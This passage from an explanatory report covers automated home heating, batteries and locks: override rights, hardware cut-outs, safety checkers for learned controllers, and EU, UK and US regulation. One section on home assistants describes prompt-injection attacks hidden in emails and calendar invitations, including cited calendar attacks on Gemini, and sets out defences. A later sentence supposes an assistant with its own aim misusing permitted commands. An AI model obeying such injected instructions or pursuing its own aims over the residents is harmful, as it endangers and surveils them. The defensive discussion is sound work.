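
Here v is the share of households that override, and k is the extra electricity each of them uses above its normal use, as a multiple of what a complying household saves. If v is 15% and the overriding households return to normal use, k is 0 and 85% of the reduction remains. For only half to remain, k would have to be about 2.3. The study estimates that in the last hour of an event, overrides made demand higher than if nobody had taken part, so a k of 2.3 is plausible for that hour. It is less plausible for a whole event, so half may be a high estimate of how much of the reduction is lost.

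These figures give a rough idea of how much Xcel gained by locking the thermostats. In Sacramento, where customers could override, an event reduced demand by an average of 0.74 kW per home. At that rate, 22,000 Colorado homes would have reduced demand by about 16 MW without a lock. Preventing overrides would have added about 2.4 MW if overrides would otherwise have eliminated 13% of the reduction, or another 16 MW if they would have eliminated half.

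At the low end, Xcel could have gained as much by enrolling about 3,300 more homes. It had some 1.3 million customers in the state, although many may not have had air conditioning or a suitable thermostat. Enrolling enough people beforehand is much better than relying on a lock, but a lock may still be justified as a last resort before a blackout, because a company can't recruit thousands of homes on the afternoon of an unexpected outage.

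Sacramento's electricity company has tried to get larger cuts in demand from its programme without preventing residents from overriding it. It charged some customers an extra 50 cents per kWh during events and slightly less at most other times. These customers reduced demand by 0.98 kW on average, compared with 0.74 kW for the others. The company had mostly recruited households that were likely to gain from the tariff, so the difference may reflect who joined. A higher price leaves the choice with residents, but running a 3 kW air conditioner through a four-hour event would cost an extra $6, which matters more to a poor household than to a rich one.

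The company also staggered the events, starting some homes later than others. In ordinary four-hour events in 2024, the reduction in demand fell from 1.32 kW per home in the best hour to 0.34 kW in the worst, because houses warmed up and residents overrode the controls. Staggering narrowed the range to between 0.48 and 0.66 kW. The average reduction was smaller, at 0.54 kW instead of 0.70 kW, but many residents put up with a warm house for less time.

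### When an override exists only on paper

A right to override is of little use to residents who don't find out in time that the system is changing something. Bourg and colleagues ran 54 events with thermostats in 63 Californian homes. They emailed participants a week before each test period, and the thermostat makers displayed notices in their apps and web pages. Researchers later interviewed nine participants. Those with one brand of thermostat remembered no notices in the app or on the device, and those with the other had seen them only in the app. The mother in the example house has no app, so she would probably notice only that her room was getting colder.

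More messages don't always help. In one test period, Bourg and colleagues changed the thermostats' settings every hour, and participants received up to seven notices per event. No thermostat completed all its commands on any test day, and the researchers suspect that people got tired of the messages. One clear message at the start of each event, giving the end time and the lowest temperature to expect, would probably work better.

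The makers of one brand in the trial let operators block the override by software. Bourg and colleagues never used this option, but an operator could use it to remotely disable a dial that had worked for years. A control in the home can also fail if it depends on a distant server, as the owners of overheated smart beds found during the Amazon outage. A usable override needs a button or dial that works without the internet and that no outside company can disable, except under an emergency limit agreed to by the household or set by law.

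Who is allowed to override the system matters as much as how it is wired. If only the account holder can override it, a resident whose son-in-law holds the account has to reach him before she can turn up her own heating. Even if she can change the setting herself, he could reverse it from his phone, so her change should hold against remote commands for a fixed period, such as until the next morning.

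Even a thermostat dial that works perfectly can't help someone who is asleep, too ill to get up or too young to understand the problem, so the house needs a minimum temperature that applies whether or not anyone acts. A family might have hours to respond to a cooling house but only minutes to leave a burning one, so the door lock has to open by hand at the first attempt.

Automation complacency is the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. The evidence for it in homes is indirect. In the trial by Bourg and colleagues, thermostats on a schedule carried out outside commands far more reliably than thermostats that residents controlled by hand. Residents with schedules may have been comfortable or may have stopped paying attention, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

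The frequent overrides that Brandon and colleagues recorded suggest that residents don't become complacent about a temperature they can feel. Complacency is probably a greater danger with a battery or an alarm, because an empty battery feels no different from a full one until the power fails. For these devices, regular tests and noticeable warnings are more useful than an override.

### Who may override what

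The table is this reference's inference from the cases, not a summary of any law or standard. "Remotely" includes control from the account holder's phone as well as control by companies.

| Function | Who may override | For how long | What nobody may switch off remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | Anyone in the house, at the wall. In a declared grid emergency, only up to a guaranteed minimum temperature | Until the next morning or until someone at the wall changes it. An emergency limit should end within a few hours | Enough heat to keep occupied rooms safe |
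| Battery | Any adult resident may hold back a reserve, unless the battery itself is a fire risk | Until a resident changes it | The reserve for heating or medical equipment, except to prevent a fire |
| Lock | Anyone inside, by hand | Always | The ability to open the door from inside |
| Smoke alarm | Anyone in the house, at the alarm | A few minutes, after which it sounds again if there is still smoke | The sensor and the siren |
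| Gas shut-off | Anyone may close the valve. Only a person standing at it may reopen it, after a check for leaks | It stays closed until that check | The leak detector and the automatic closing |

Most of the table is based on which mistake is easier to undo. Overheating a house for an evening costs a few dollars, but reopening a gas valve can destroy the house, so a remote command may close the valve but not open it. Closing it can still leave residents without heat in winter, so whoever closes it remotely should have to make sure that someone checks on them.

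The heating rule is a compromise that some people who think residents should always have the final say would reject, because it lets a company keep the mother's room colder than she wants. It is acceptable only if the minimum temperature is warm enough for her, and a company can't tell that from a thermostat in the hall. Households with a frail or ill resident should be able to register in advance for a higher minimum without losing their payment. California's spokespeople promised something similar in 2008, but a family could rely on it only if it were in the rule itself.

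The lock rule is hardest on families caring for someone with dementia, who might walk out on a winter night. A lock that kept the person in would also trap them in a fire. Alerting a carer when the door opens avoids trapping them, but it only works if the carer is close enough to reach the person before they get cold.

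## Which technical safeguards keep automated control within safe limits?

Something must enforce a home's minimum temperature, and its limits on pressure, current and overheating, when no resident can act. The most dependable safety devices don't rely on the controller. Most of them shut equipment down, so they can stop a boiler from overheating but can't keep a bedroom above its minimum temperature.

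### Limits that work without the controller

A thermal cut-out can be as simple as a metal strip that bends as it heats up and breaks the circuit to a heater. A pressure relief valve has a spring that holds it shut until the water pressure gets too high. A home battery's management system measures the cells' voltage, current and temperature, and disconnects them when a reading leaves the safe range. The system usually contains software, but that software is separate from the program that decides when to buy and sell electricity. A mechanical key opens a smart lock whose electronics have failed.

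A hijacked heating app, a bad forecast or a faulty update can't change the temperature at which the metal strip in a thermal cutoff bends. But safety devices have weaknesses too. A relief valve can seize up if nobody tests it, and a door key doesn't help a family locked out without it. Battery management can disconnect a battery but can't repair a defective cell that overheats by itself, which may be why Tesla drained its recalled Powerwalls.

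Some temperature limiters and cut-outs reset themselves once the equipment cools, which restores the heating but can hide a fault that recurs every night. Others need a person to reset them, so somebody has to look at the boiler, but the house stays cold until they do.

These temperature devices can only stop a heater, so the family also needs something that turns the heat on to protect the mother in the example house from cold. This could be a second, simple thermostat, set to 16 °C and wired to start the heat pump regardless of the main controller's commands. It would still need electricity and a working heat pump.

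### How IEC 60730 grades control software

IEC 60730 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for automatic controls in household equipment. It covers functional safety, which means that a control reliably detects a dangerous condition and responds to it (IEC, *Automatic electrical controls*, 2022). A separate part on temperature controls covers boiler thermostats, temperature limiters and thermal cut-outs (BSI, *Automatic electrical controls*).

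Manufacturers once relied mainly on metal-strip switches and mechanical relays for safety, and laboratories tested their durability. According to the testing company Intertek (2026), chips and firmware can fail in ways that such tests don't reveal, so the standard gained an Annex H for electronic controls. The annex sorts control functions into three classes. The examples in the last column are only illustrative, because a product's own standard may determine its class.

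| Class | Purpose of the function | Faults it must tolerate | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody relies on it for safety | No functional safety evaluation | Choosing the cheapest hour to heat |
| B | Preventing fire, electric shock or injury | Any single fault | Firmware that stops an overheating heater |
| C | Preventing special hazards, such as an explosion | A first fault and a second | Firmware that shuts off the gas when a burner fails to light |

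Microchip, which makes chips used in such controls, gives essentially the same definitions in its *Background Information*. For a Class C control, a manufacturer can build either two channels that do the same job or one reliable channel with independent monitoring. Evaluators of Class B and C controls introduce hardware faults, test for electrical interference, and examine how the manufacturer wrote, tested and tracked its firmware.

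The class depends on the function's purpose, not its complexity. A manufacturer can therefore keep a learned model in Class A by using a small, separate circuit to prevent fires. If the model were the only protection, it would need a Class B evaluation, which would be much harder to pass.

The classes may not protect the mother much. If the manufacturer treats room heating as a matter of comfort, the software that leaves her cold falls into Class A and gets no functional safety evaluation. Even a fault test might not catch the error, because every circuit can work while the occupancy model wrongly labels the house as empty. According to Intertek, IEC 60730 doesn't explicitly require a risk assessment, although a product's own standard may.

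### A checker between the model and the heat pump

In a supervised controller, the learned model proposes an action but can't send it. A simpler program, the checker, predicts what the action would do and lets it through only if the result stays within fixed limits. For the example house, it could work like this:

```
every 15 minutes:
    T = indoor temperature
    proposed = learned_model(all sensor readings)

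    if T is missing or implausible:
        action = fallback
    else if predict(T, proposed) is between 16 and 26 °C:
        action = proposed
    else:
        action = fallback

    send action to the heat pump
    record T, proposed and action
```

The fallback here is the heat pump's own thermostat, set to 16 °C. The prediction uses the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the heat pump's output and the rate at which the house loses heat, but not the estimate of whether anyone is at home.

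On the night when the occupancy model misses the mother, it is −10 °C outside and the house starts at 20 °C. After two and three-quarter hours without heating, the house is at 16.1 °C. Another 15 minutes would take it to 15.8 °C, so the checker blocks the order to stay off. The thermostat takes over and starts the heat pump when the house reaches 16 °C:

time until heating resumes = 20 · ln(30 / 26) ≈ 2.9 hours

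Over eight hours, this floor costs the family about 16 cents more than leaving the heat pump off, counting the electricity needed to reheat the house afterwards. A floor of 18 °C would turn the heating back on after 1.4 hours and cost about another 12 cents.

A second thermostat can enforce a single minimum temperature without any prediction. Prediction is more useful when an action has delayed effects, as with underfloor heating that keeps releasing heat after its valve closes, or when several devices share a limit. *Protecting residential electrical panels and service through model predictive control* (2024) describes a field test of a shared limit in a house. Planning software chose settings for the heat pump and water heater, while a lower layer of simple rules switched devices off in stages when total current approached an unsafe level. The rules also predicted when the heat pump would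 defrost itself, because its backup heater causes some of the highest peaks in demand during defrosting.

### Where the checker fails

If the thermometer reads three degrees too high, the checker won't restore the heating until the house has actually cooled to 13 °C, after 5.3 hours. If the thermometer is stuck at 20 °C, the checker may never restore it. A second thermometer in the mother's room would help, particularly if the checker uses the lower of the two readings. If two sensors disagree, the checker can't determine which is wrong, but with three it can use the middle value. More sensors also mean more batteries to replace.

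A second occupancy sensor should work differently from the first. The motion sensors in the Texas house missed people 47.4% of the time. If two such sensors made independent errors, both would miss someone 22% of the time, but they will tend to make the same errors, such as missing a woman who is asleep. A pressure sensor under her mattress would probably detect her, though she may not want her son-in-law's app to show when she is in bed.

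The checker's prediction can also be wrong. *CommonPower* (2024) describes a simulation in which a controller overestimated the outdoor temperature for a long period when planning a home's heating. It couldn't keep the house within its limits, and the simulation failed after about 30 hours. A controller that planned for the worst case stayed closest to the target temperature. The example house is less vulnerable to this error because its checker measures the temperature every 15 minutes. If its outdoor reading were ten degrees too high, the indoor temperature would fall only about 0.1 °C below the minimum before the next check.

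A badly chosen limit can harm residents even when the checker enforces it perfectly. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) simulated the heating of a bedroom in a Swiss apartment. Their checker enforced the grid operator's requested limit on energy use. It divided the remaining energy allowance by the remaining time, then let the heating use somewhat more than that average when the room was cold or electricity was cheap.

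The learned controller met every grid request with the checker but missed some without it. Over a simulated month, adding the checker increased energy use by 8%, cost by 7% and discomfort by 3%. The combined system kept the room slightly less comfortable than an ordinary thermostat did, but used about half as much energy. Jüni and colleagues suggest that such grid requests may be unsuitable in extreme weather. Their checker, called a safety filter, guaranteed a limit that protected the grid rather than the bedroom's occupant.

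A checker that rejects unsafe actions can't protect a home when no safe action exists. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a checker can guarantee the safety of a simulated robot car because the car can always stop. A house in January has no such fallback, because it keeps cooling when everything is off. If the heat pump breaks or a power cut outlasts the battery, rejecting actions won't warm the house, so the checker should alert someone who can bring a heater or take the occupants somewhere warm.

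A checker that looks only 15 minutes ahead also leaves little reserve heat for a power cut. A house at 16.4 °C passes the check, but if the power fails ten minutes later, the family starts the power cut in a cold house. The checker could require a higher temperature when a storm is forecast, though this would take some extra heating.

### What tests have found

Many learned controllers are trained to stay within limits only through penalties for crossing them. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of the field, this doesn't guarantee that a controller will stay within its limits at any particular moment. One remedy it lists is to replace a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one.

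In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) tested a safety checker on real equipment. They built four copies of a household electrical circuit with solar panels and batteries, and used electric heaters to imitate a family's consumption and a car charger. They rotated four control methods between the circuits for 48 days. Each method generated new settings every 15 minutes, and every five seconds the checker adjusted them as little as possible to keep the power at the grid connection within its limit. If the settings were too far outside the limits, the battery returned to simply storing and using the home's own solar power.

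The checker reduced the risk of exceeding the grid limit but did not remove it. The reinforcement learning controller still exceeded the limit by a total of 593.9 watt-hours, the same as drawing 1 kW too much for 36 minutes. A controller made of simple learned decision trees exceeded it by 27.1 watt-hours, or less than two minutes at 1 kW. Reinforcement learning also cost 25.5% more than the other methods, mostly because it was still learning. Fixed rules, the decision trees and model predictive control differed by only 0.6% in cost, so the more complicated methods would have saved the household almost nothing. Ruddick and colleagues describe their checker as error-prone, though they found it useful with all four control methods.

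Building a strict limit into a controller doesn't ensure that the limit holds. In a simulated Brussels house, Liebeskind and colleagues compared controllers designed to obey comfort limits strictly with controllers that weighed discomfort against energy use. Compared with the second group at the highest of twelve comfort weights, the strict controllers reduced violations by 11% to 43% but used 7% to 33% more energy. Every strict controller still broke the limits, by an average of 4 to 13 degree-hours over two weeks (one degree-hour is one degree outside the limits for one hour). Some violations were unavoidable because the house could start outside its limits and had no cooling.

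Another approach is to prove before installation that a learned controller will stay within its limits. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, simulated eight small houses in Morocco for a year, with a permitted range of 20 to 26 °C. They calculated that the next temperature could differ by at most just under 1 °C between a recorded situation and a similar unrecorded one. If every recorded temperature stays at least that far inside the range, temperatures in similar situations should stay inside it too.

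The proof doesn't cover the whole permitted temperature range. It requires the recorded temperatures to stay above about 21 °C, so the records contain almost no examples of a colder room. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a house at 20.2 °C after a power cut, although that temperature is permitted. Ziadi and colleagues also retrained the controller to give comfort 99% of the weight before certifying it. An earlier version had at least one house outside the range 15.4% of the time, compared with 46.6% for simple rules. The study's headline energy saving of 27.6% came from a different controller, which was outside the range 37.8% of the time.

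### Safeguards for a home assistant

A home assistant needs safeguards besides a temperature floor, which doesn't help a family decide which emails to trust or who should be able to open the front door. Each of these other safeguards makes the assistant a little less convenient.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Access only to named devices | Commands to anything off the list, whether from a mistake or an attack | The family has to use a key, a switch or another app for those devices |
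| A separate, revocable credential for each person and service | Continued access by a former partner, a guest or an abandoned app | Everyone needs an account, and someone has to cancel old ones |
| Confirmation for locks and heaters | Commands that nobody in the house wants | An extra step each time, and a delay if nobody answers |
| Separation of messages from commands | Hidden instructions in an email or invitation | The user has to repeat a request that arrives in a message |

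Software outside the model should enforce these restrictions. Telling a model never to unlock the door only adds a sentence to the text it reads, and an attacker may be able to add another that overrides it. If the assistant has no credential for the lock, the lock will reject the command whatever the model has read. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents, reports a growing number of proposals for this kind of structural separation.

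Narrow access can prevent an assistant from being useful. The open-source platform Home Assistant has an interface that lets a language model control only the devices a user exposes. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez rejected this interface because it excluded administrative tasks, and gave their agents a broader one. An assistant with enough access to repair a heating routine can also damage one that works, so a family might let it suggest repairs and have a person approve them.

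Separate credentials let the wife cancel her former husband's access without resetting every device. But she may lack the authority to do so if his is the only administrator account. An offline lock may also keep accepting his old credential until it reconnects.

Ordinary software should write each confirmation request and include the exact command, such as "Unlock the front door?" If the model wrote the question, hidden instructions could make it describe the command as something harmless. People who have to confirm every lamp command will soon stop reading the requests, so confirmation should be limited to actions such as unlocking a door or turning off the heating. In June 2025, after Nassi and colleagues had reported their calendar attacks, Google published a list of five kinds of defence for Gemini, including a confirmation system. The researchers report that these defences were either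 ineffective or not yet in use during their study, so their attacks don't show how well Gemini's confirmations work now.

Several commands that each look harmless can also be dangerous together, a problem that Jing and colleagues describe for AI agents in general. If the assistant asks for confirmation only when the temperature changes by more than two degrees, it could lower a house from 20 °C to 14 °C in six one-degree steps without asking. A 16 °C floor would prevent this because it limits the temperature of the house rather than the size of each change.

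One way to separate messages from commands is to use two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a list of steps. The second processes incoming email but has no access to devices, and it can return only the kind of information the list specifies, such as a date. Ordinary software then carries out the steps. An emailed invitation that contains an order to open the window can't add a step to the list.

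A calendar invitation can still supply false information, even if it contains no hidden instruction. Suppose the husband asks the assistant to turn the heating down whenever the calendar shows the family is away. A stranger's invitation to a weekend trip could then cause the assistant to turn the heating down while the family is home.

### Working offline, updating safely and keeping records

A family can test whether its home works offline by unplugging the router for an evening. The heating should hold its temperature, the door should open from inside, and the wall switches and smoke alarm should work. Residents would lose remote control and probably voice commands. A bed with buttons that worked offline would have stayed adjustable during the Amazon outage. Devices designed to work offline can still connect to receive security updates.

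Staged updates limit the number of homes that a faulty update can reach. The manufacturer installs the new version in a small share of homes, watches for trouble and then extends it to more. The chance that a trial group contains at least one affected home is:

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here q is the share of homes the fault affects and n is the number of homes in the trial. If the fault affects one home in a thousand, a trial in 500 homes has a 39% chance of including an affected home, while a trial in 3,000 has a 95% chance. The trial also has to last long enough and take place in the right season. The Nest fault took about two weeks to appear, and a heating fault might not appear in July.

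A device also needs a way to undo a failed update. It can keep the previous version in memory and return to it if the new one fails to start or stops controlling the heat pump. This has to work without the internet, since the faulty update may have broken the connection. However, a slow release leaves some homes exposed to a known security flaw for longer, and returning to an old version can bring back a flaw that the update had fixed. Urgent security fixes may therefore justify a faster release and a block on returning to the vulnerable version.

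After a failure, such as a night without heating, logs can help prevent a repeat. A useful entry records the sensor readings, the software version, the proposed action, the checker's decision, the account or company that sent any command, and whether the device confirmed it. This lets an engineer tell whether a heat pump stopped because of a wrong occupancy estimate, a command from the electricity company or a command from a former husband's phone. Logs are mainly for finding faults, but they may also matter in court.

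A controlling husband could use the log and the app's status updates to watch the rest of the family. The system could reduce this danger by storing detailed entries in the house, deleting them after a few weeks and letting every adult resident see who has read them. But if it deletes them too soon, nobody can trace a fault that appears once each winter.

### Which safeguards should come first?

The order below is a judgement, because each test described above examined only one kind of safeguard. Measures that protect people against the widest range of causes of harm come first.

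| Order | Safeguard | Failures it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent limits, including a temperature floor | Dangerous heat, cold or current, whoever or whatever gave the order | The equipment breaks, or the limit is wrong for the person |
| 2 | Local operation with hand controls | Loss of the internet, a company's servers or an account | The power fails, or a resident can't reach the control |
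| 3 | Second sensors of a different kind | Wrong readings and people whom one sensor misses | Both sensors fail together |
| 4 | Named devices and revocable credentials | Strangers, former partners and mistaken commands reaching critical devices | Someone misuses access they still have |
| 5 | Separated messages and confirmations | Hidden instructions and misunderstood requests | A message contains false information, or a user agrees without reading |
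| 6 | Staged updates with a way back | A manufacturer's mistake reaching many homes at once | The fault is rare or appears only in cold weather |
| 7 | Logs | Faults that would recur because nobody could trace them | The first harm has already happened |

Some people should adopt these safeguards in a different order. A woman whose former partner still has a login should cancel it before she buys a second thermometer. A manufacturer with a million customers should make staged updates an early priority, since a single faulty update could stop the heating in all of their homes.

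Even with every safeguard in place, a long power cut can leave the house cold, a fall detector can miss a fall, and two people can disagree about what is safe. Of the remaining dangers, engineering does least to prevent the misuse of permitted commands. An account holder who lives in the house can set the heating to 16 °C every night and watch the porch camera all day without crossing any limit. A home assistant with an aim of its own could do the same if its permissions covered the thermostat and the camera.

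## What do safety, security and AI laws require before and after sale?

Manufacturers can leave out most of these safeguards unless a law requires them. The laws that apply to the example house depend on where it is. The EU has separate laws on AI, the security of connected products and general product safety. The UK and the US have no comparable AI law for household devices, and rely on narrower security rules and on recalls. The rules in all three places cover hacking more thoroughly than hazards such as a bedroom getting too cold.

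### When is a home system "high-risk" in the EU?

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest requirements apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A home system can enter that class as part of a product:

high-risk = listed product + safety component + outside certification

All three conditions have to hold. A product is "listed" if it falls under one of the EU safety laws named in the Act's first annex. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), these laws cover products including machinery, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and gas-burning appliances. A Wi-Fi thermostat, lock or camera counts as radio equipment. The EU's law on low-voltage electrical goods is not on the list, so a plain electric heater without a radio is not classed as high-risk by this route, whatever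 software it contains.

The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger any of these. The provider, usually the manufacturer, decides the intended purpose. Convenience, automation and user assistance don't count as safety purposes, but a manufacturer that describes its software as a comfort feature still has to consider what happens if the software fails.

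In one Commission example, software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could start a fire, cause an explosion or release carbon monoxide, even though the software has no safety purpose. In another, software that plans heating around a family's habits is not a safety component if its failure would only make people uncomfortable or raise their bills.

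The Commission expects most smart thermostats to be in the second group. This seems right for the couple in the example house, who would wake up cold and turn the dial, but wrong for the mother, whose room could get dangerously cold if the controller failed to detect her. A footnote in the draft allows for people like her by saying that thermostats, smart locks and child locks can be safety components, depending on their design and foreseeable use, particularly where children or vulnerable people are concerned. The Commission also counts false negatives as failures, so an occupancy model that overlooks a woman in bed has failed.

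A manufacturer could avoid the classification by making the failure harmless. If a separate thermostat keeps the house at or above 16 °C whatever the learned model does, the model's mistakes are much more likely to cause only discomfort and extra expense. The rule therefore gives manufacturers some reason to add this backup, if they believe a regulator would otherwise treat the model-controlled thermostat as a safety component.

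They may not believe it, because of the condition about outside certification. A gas boiler needs approval before sale from an independent organisation called a notified body. Manufacturers may assess the safety of their own radio equipment, and the Commission notes that they can do so without following official standards. For some other radio equipment requirements, they may assess their own products only if they follow such standards, which the Commission treats as equivalent to an outside check. The draft doesn't specify which of these rules decides the class of a Wi-Fi thermostat, so even one that could endanger the mother might not be high-risk.

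In a smoke alarm, a learned model that decides whether smoke is real clearly has a safety purpose. But the EU requires outside certification of smoke alarms under its construction products law, which is not on the AI Act's list. The only law on that list that covers a connected alarm is the one on radio equipment, so the alarm's class is as uncertain as the thermostat's.

The final guidelines could settle these points. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The guidelines are not law, but regulators will probably start from them.

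### Does the infrastructure route reach inside a house?

An AI system can also be high-risk as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this category much more narrowly than its wording, which could describe a thermostat or a home battery. They define the supply of heating as district heating, in which a central plant heats many buildings. They also require that the system directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and that a member state has formally identified the organisation using it as critical.

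The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a "narrow gateway". It is narrow because its purpose, as set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, is to prevent failures that threaten people "at large scale". A heating failure in one house wouldn't qualify, but a faulty update to a million heat pumps could. Even then, the Commission's interpretation would generally exclude the manufacturer unless a member state had identified it as critical.

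The route therefore doesn't cover equipment in the example house, but it could cover the software that sends commands to that equipment. The EU's list of essential electricity services includes demand response, energy storage and the pooling of many small electricity sources. If a state has identified the family's electricity company as critical, and the company uses AI to turn down heat pumps before a cable overheats, that AI could be high-risk. A program that picks the cheapest hour to charge batteries would not be. The family might never learn that the company has been identified as critical, because the company needn't tell even the firm that supplies the AI.

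The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies a system that detects unusual patterns in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about shutting down equipment, but not if it detects them so that a human operator can check them. This line is hard to draw because both systems advise a person who then decides, and a company could describe the same program either way.

Other parts of the high-risk list concern recognising people and their emotions, and can apply to household products. The table gives the likely result for several systems under the draft guidelines.

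| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat that learns a schedule | Usually not | Its failure normally causes discomfort |
| AI that controls combustion in a gas boiler | Yes, if its failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide | Gas appliances need outside certification |
| Lock that opens for registered faces | Usually not | Residents agreed to register and present themselves at the door |
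| Software that identifies a burglar from a private camera's pictures | Yes | It identifies people without their active involvement |
| Home assistant | Usually not | Its purpose is convenience |
| Home assistant that infers anger or sadness from a voice | Yes | It recognises emotions from biometric data |
| Electricity company's control software | Rarely | It must protect the infrastructure of a company identified as critical |

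An assistant that listened for anger in the mother's voice would therefore face stricter AI rules than one that could turn off her heating. One that listened for signs of pain or tiredness would not be high-risk on that ground, because detecting these doesn't count as recognising emotions.

The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems built by the same group of companies as their underlying general-purpose model. This appears to include ordinary assistants such as Google's Gemini for Home. The AI Act also requires an assistant to make clear that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious, but neither rule covers when it may switch off a heat pump.

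### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to stop it with a button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The provider must make them aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

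Closing a gas boiler's valve prevents an explosion but lets the house cool. A manufacturer that considered only combustion could call this a safe state, but if it also considered a frail resident in January, it would add a warning or a second source of heat. Article 14 refers to risks to health, which supports counting cold as a risk, but it sets no minimum temperature.

The article is also written for systems that somebody has the job of overseeing. A business that uses high-risk AI must assign this job to competent people. The Act exempts anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the husband has no duty to oversee the boiler or to let his mother-in-law do so. In a home, the article therefore works mainly through the product's design. It would require the boiler to have a way to stop the AI, but it wouldn't guarantee that the mother-in-law could reach it or that the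 husband couldn't reverse her decision from his phone.

These requirements are not yet in force. The Omnibus moved them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, biometrics and the other uses in the same annex, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. They also moved the detailed requirements for AI in machinery into the EU's machinery law, with the same August 2028 deadline.

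Models already on sale are exempt from the new requirements for much longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of an AI-controlled boiler in July 2028, it can keep selling that model for years under the exemption, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives the manufacturer a reason to postpone improvements. A boiler bought in 2033 could still be heating a house in the late 2040s. Existing gas safety law would still apply.

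### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers most products that connect to another device or a network, whether or not they contain AI. It also covers the manufacturer's cloud services if the product needs them to work. In the example house, it would cover the thermostat, inverter, lock, cameras and kitchen speaker, along with the manufacturers' servers they need to work.

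Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties also cover products it sold years ago.

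This would help the family after an attack like the one on French supermarket refrigeration, but it might not have applied to the DJI vacuum cleaners. The Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a malicious person has used without the owner's permission. Azdoufal gained access to the vacuums by accident, so DJI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

The main requirements start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to ensure that their products have no known exploitable flaws when sold, use secure default settings and, where appropriate, install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. They must also design products to keep essential functions available after an attack, which is similar to requiring a fallback. Products sold before that date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Until then, connected radio equipment has to meet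 narrower EU cybersecurity rules that have applied since August 2025.

Manufacturers will also have to fix flaws throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. A heating controller might last fifteen years. If its manufacturer supported it for only five, the household would have no guarantee of security fixes for the remaining ten years, although a regulator could object that five years was too short.

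Smart locks, security cameras, alarm systems and general-purpose home assistants belong to a stricter class called important products. Their manufacturers need an outside assessment unless they fully follow official standards or certain equivalent specifications. An ordinary thermostat isn't in this class, so its manufacturer can do the assessment itself. The kitchen speaker therefore gets closer scrutiny for its security against hackers than for how it controls the heating.

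A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers it. But a secure thermostat can still misjudge whether the mother is home. It can also accept commands from her daughter's former husband, because the Cyber Resilience Act is aimed at unauthorised access and his login is valid.

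### Britain's rules for passwords, chargers and remote control

The UK's connected-product security rules took effect on 29 April 2024. They prohibit shared default passwords and require manufacturers to publish a way to report security problems. Manufacturers must also state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The rules don't set a minimum length, so a manufacturer can comply by clearly promising a single year. Buyers can compare these periods before choosing a device, but this doesn't help tenants whose landlord chose it for them.

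Car chargers have more demanding rules, although a heat pump that fails in January is far more dangerous than a car that fails to charge. The 2021 regulations that require random delays also require chargers to keep working if they lose their communications network, and to let people override the delay. A heating system needs the same local operation and manual control.

The Energy Act 2023 let ministers make similar rules for other energy-smart appliances, which can change their electricity use in response to a signal. It also let them require firms that control households' electricity use to hold a licence. In April 2025 the government set out plans to use both powers, beginning with security and grid-stability requirements for appliances such as heat pumps and home batteries. Licensing by Ofgem would follow. Whether the Act protects people from being left in a cold room depends on what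 ministers put in the regulations and licences, such as a limit on how far a company may lower the heating.

The advantage of a licence over a product standard is that it can govern what a company does after the sale. For example, a safe heat pump can still leave a house cold if an electricity company keeps switching it off. A regulator that can fine the company or withdraw its licence can deal with this directly.

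### Recalls and state laws in the US

In the US, a company that learns its product may have a dangerous defect generally has 24 hours to inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission usually negotiates a recall with the company, but can order one after a formal process. The recalls of the Nest Protect and the Tesla Powerwall 2 show that this system can handle faulty software and remote repairs. But it applies mainly after a product has reached homes, and it works better for a battery that catches fire than for a thermostat that operates as designed but lets a bedroom get too cold.

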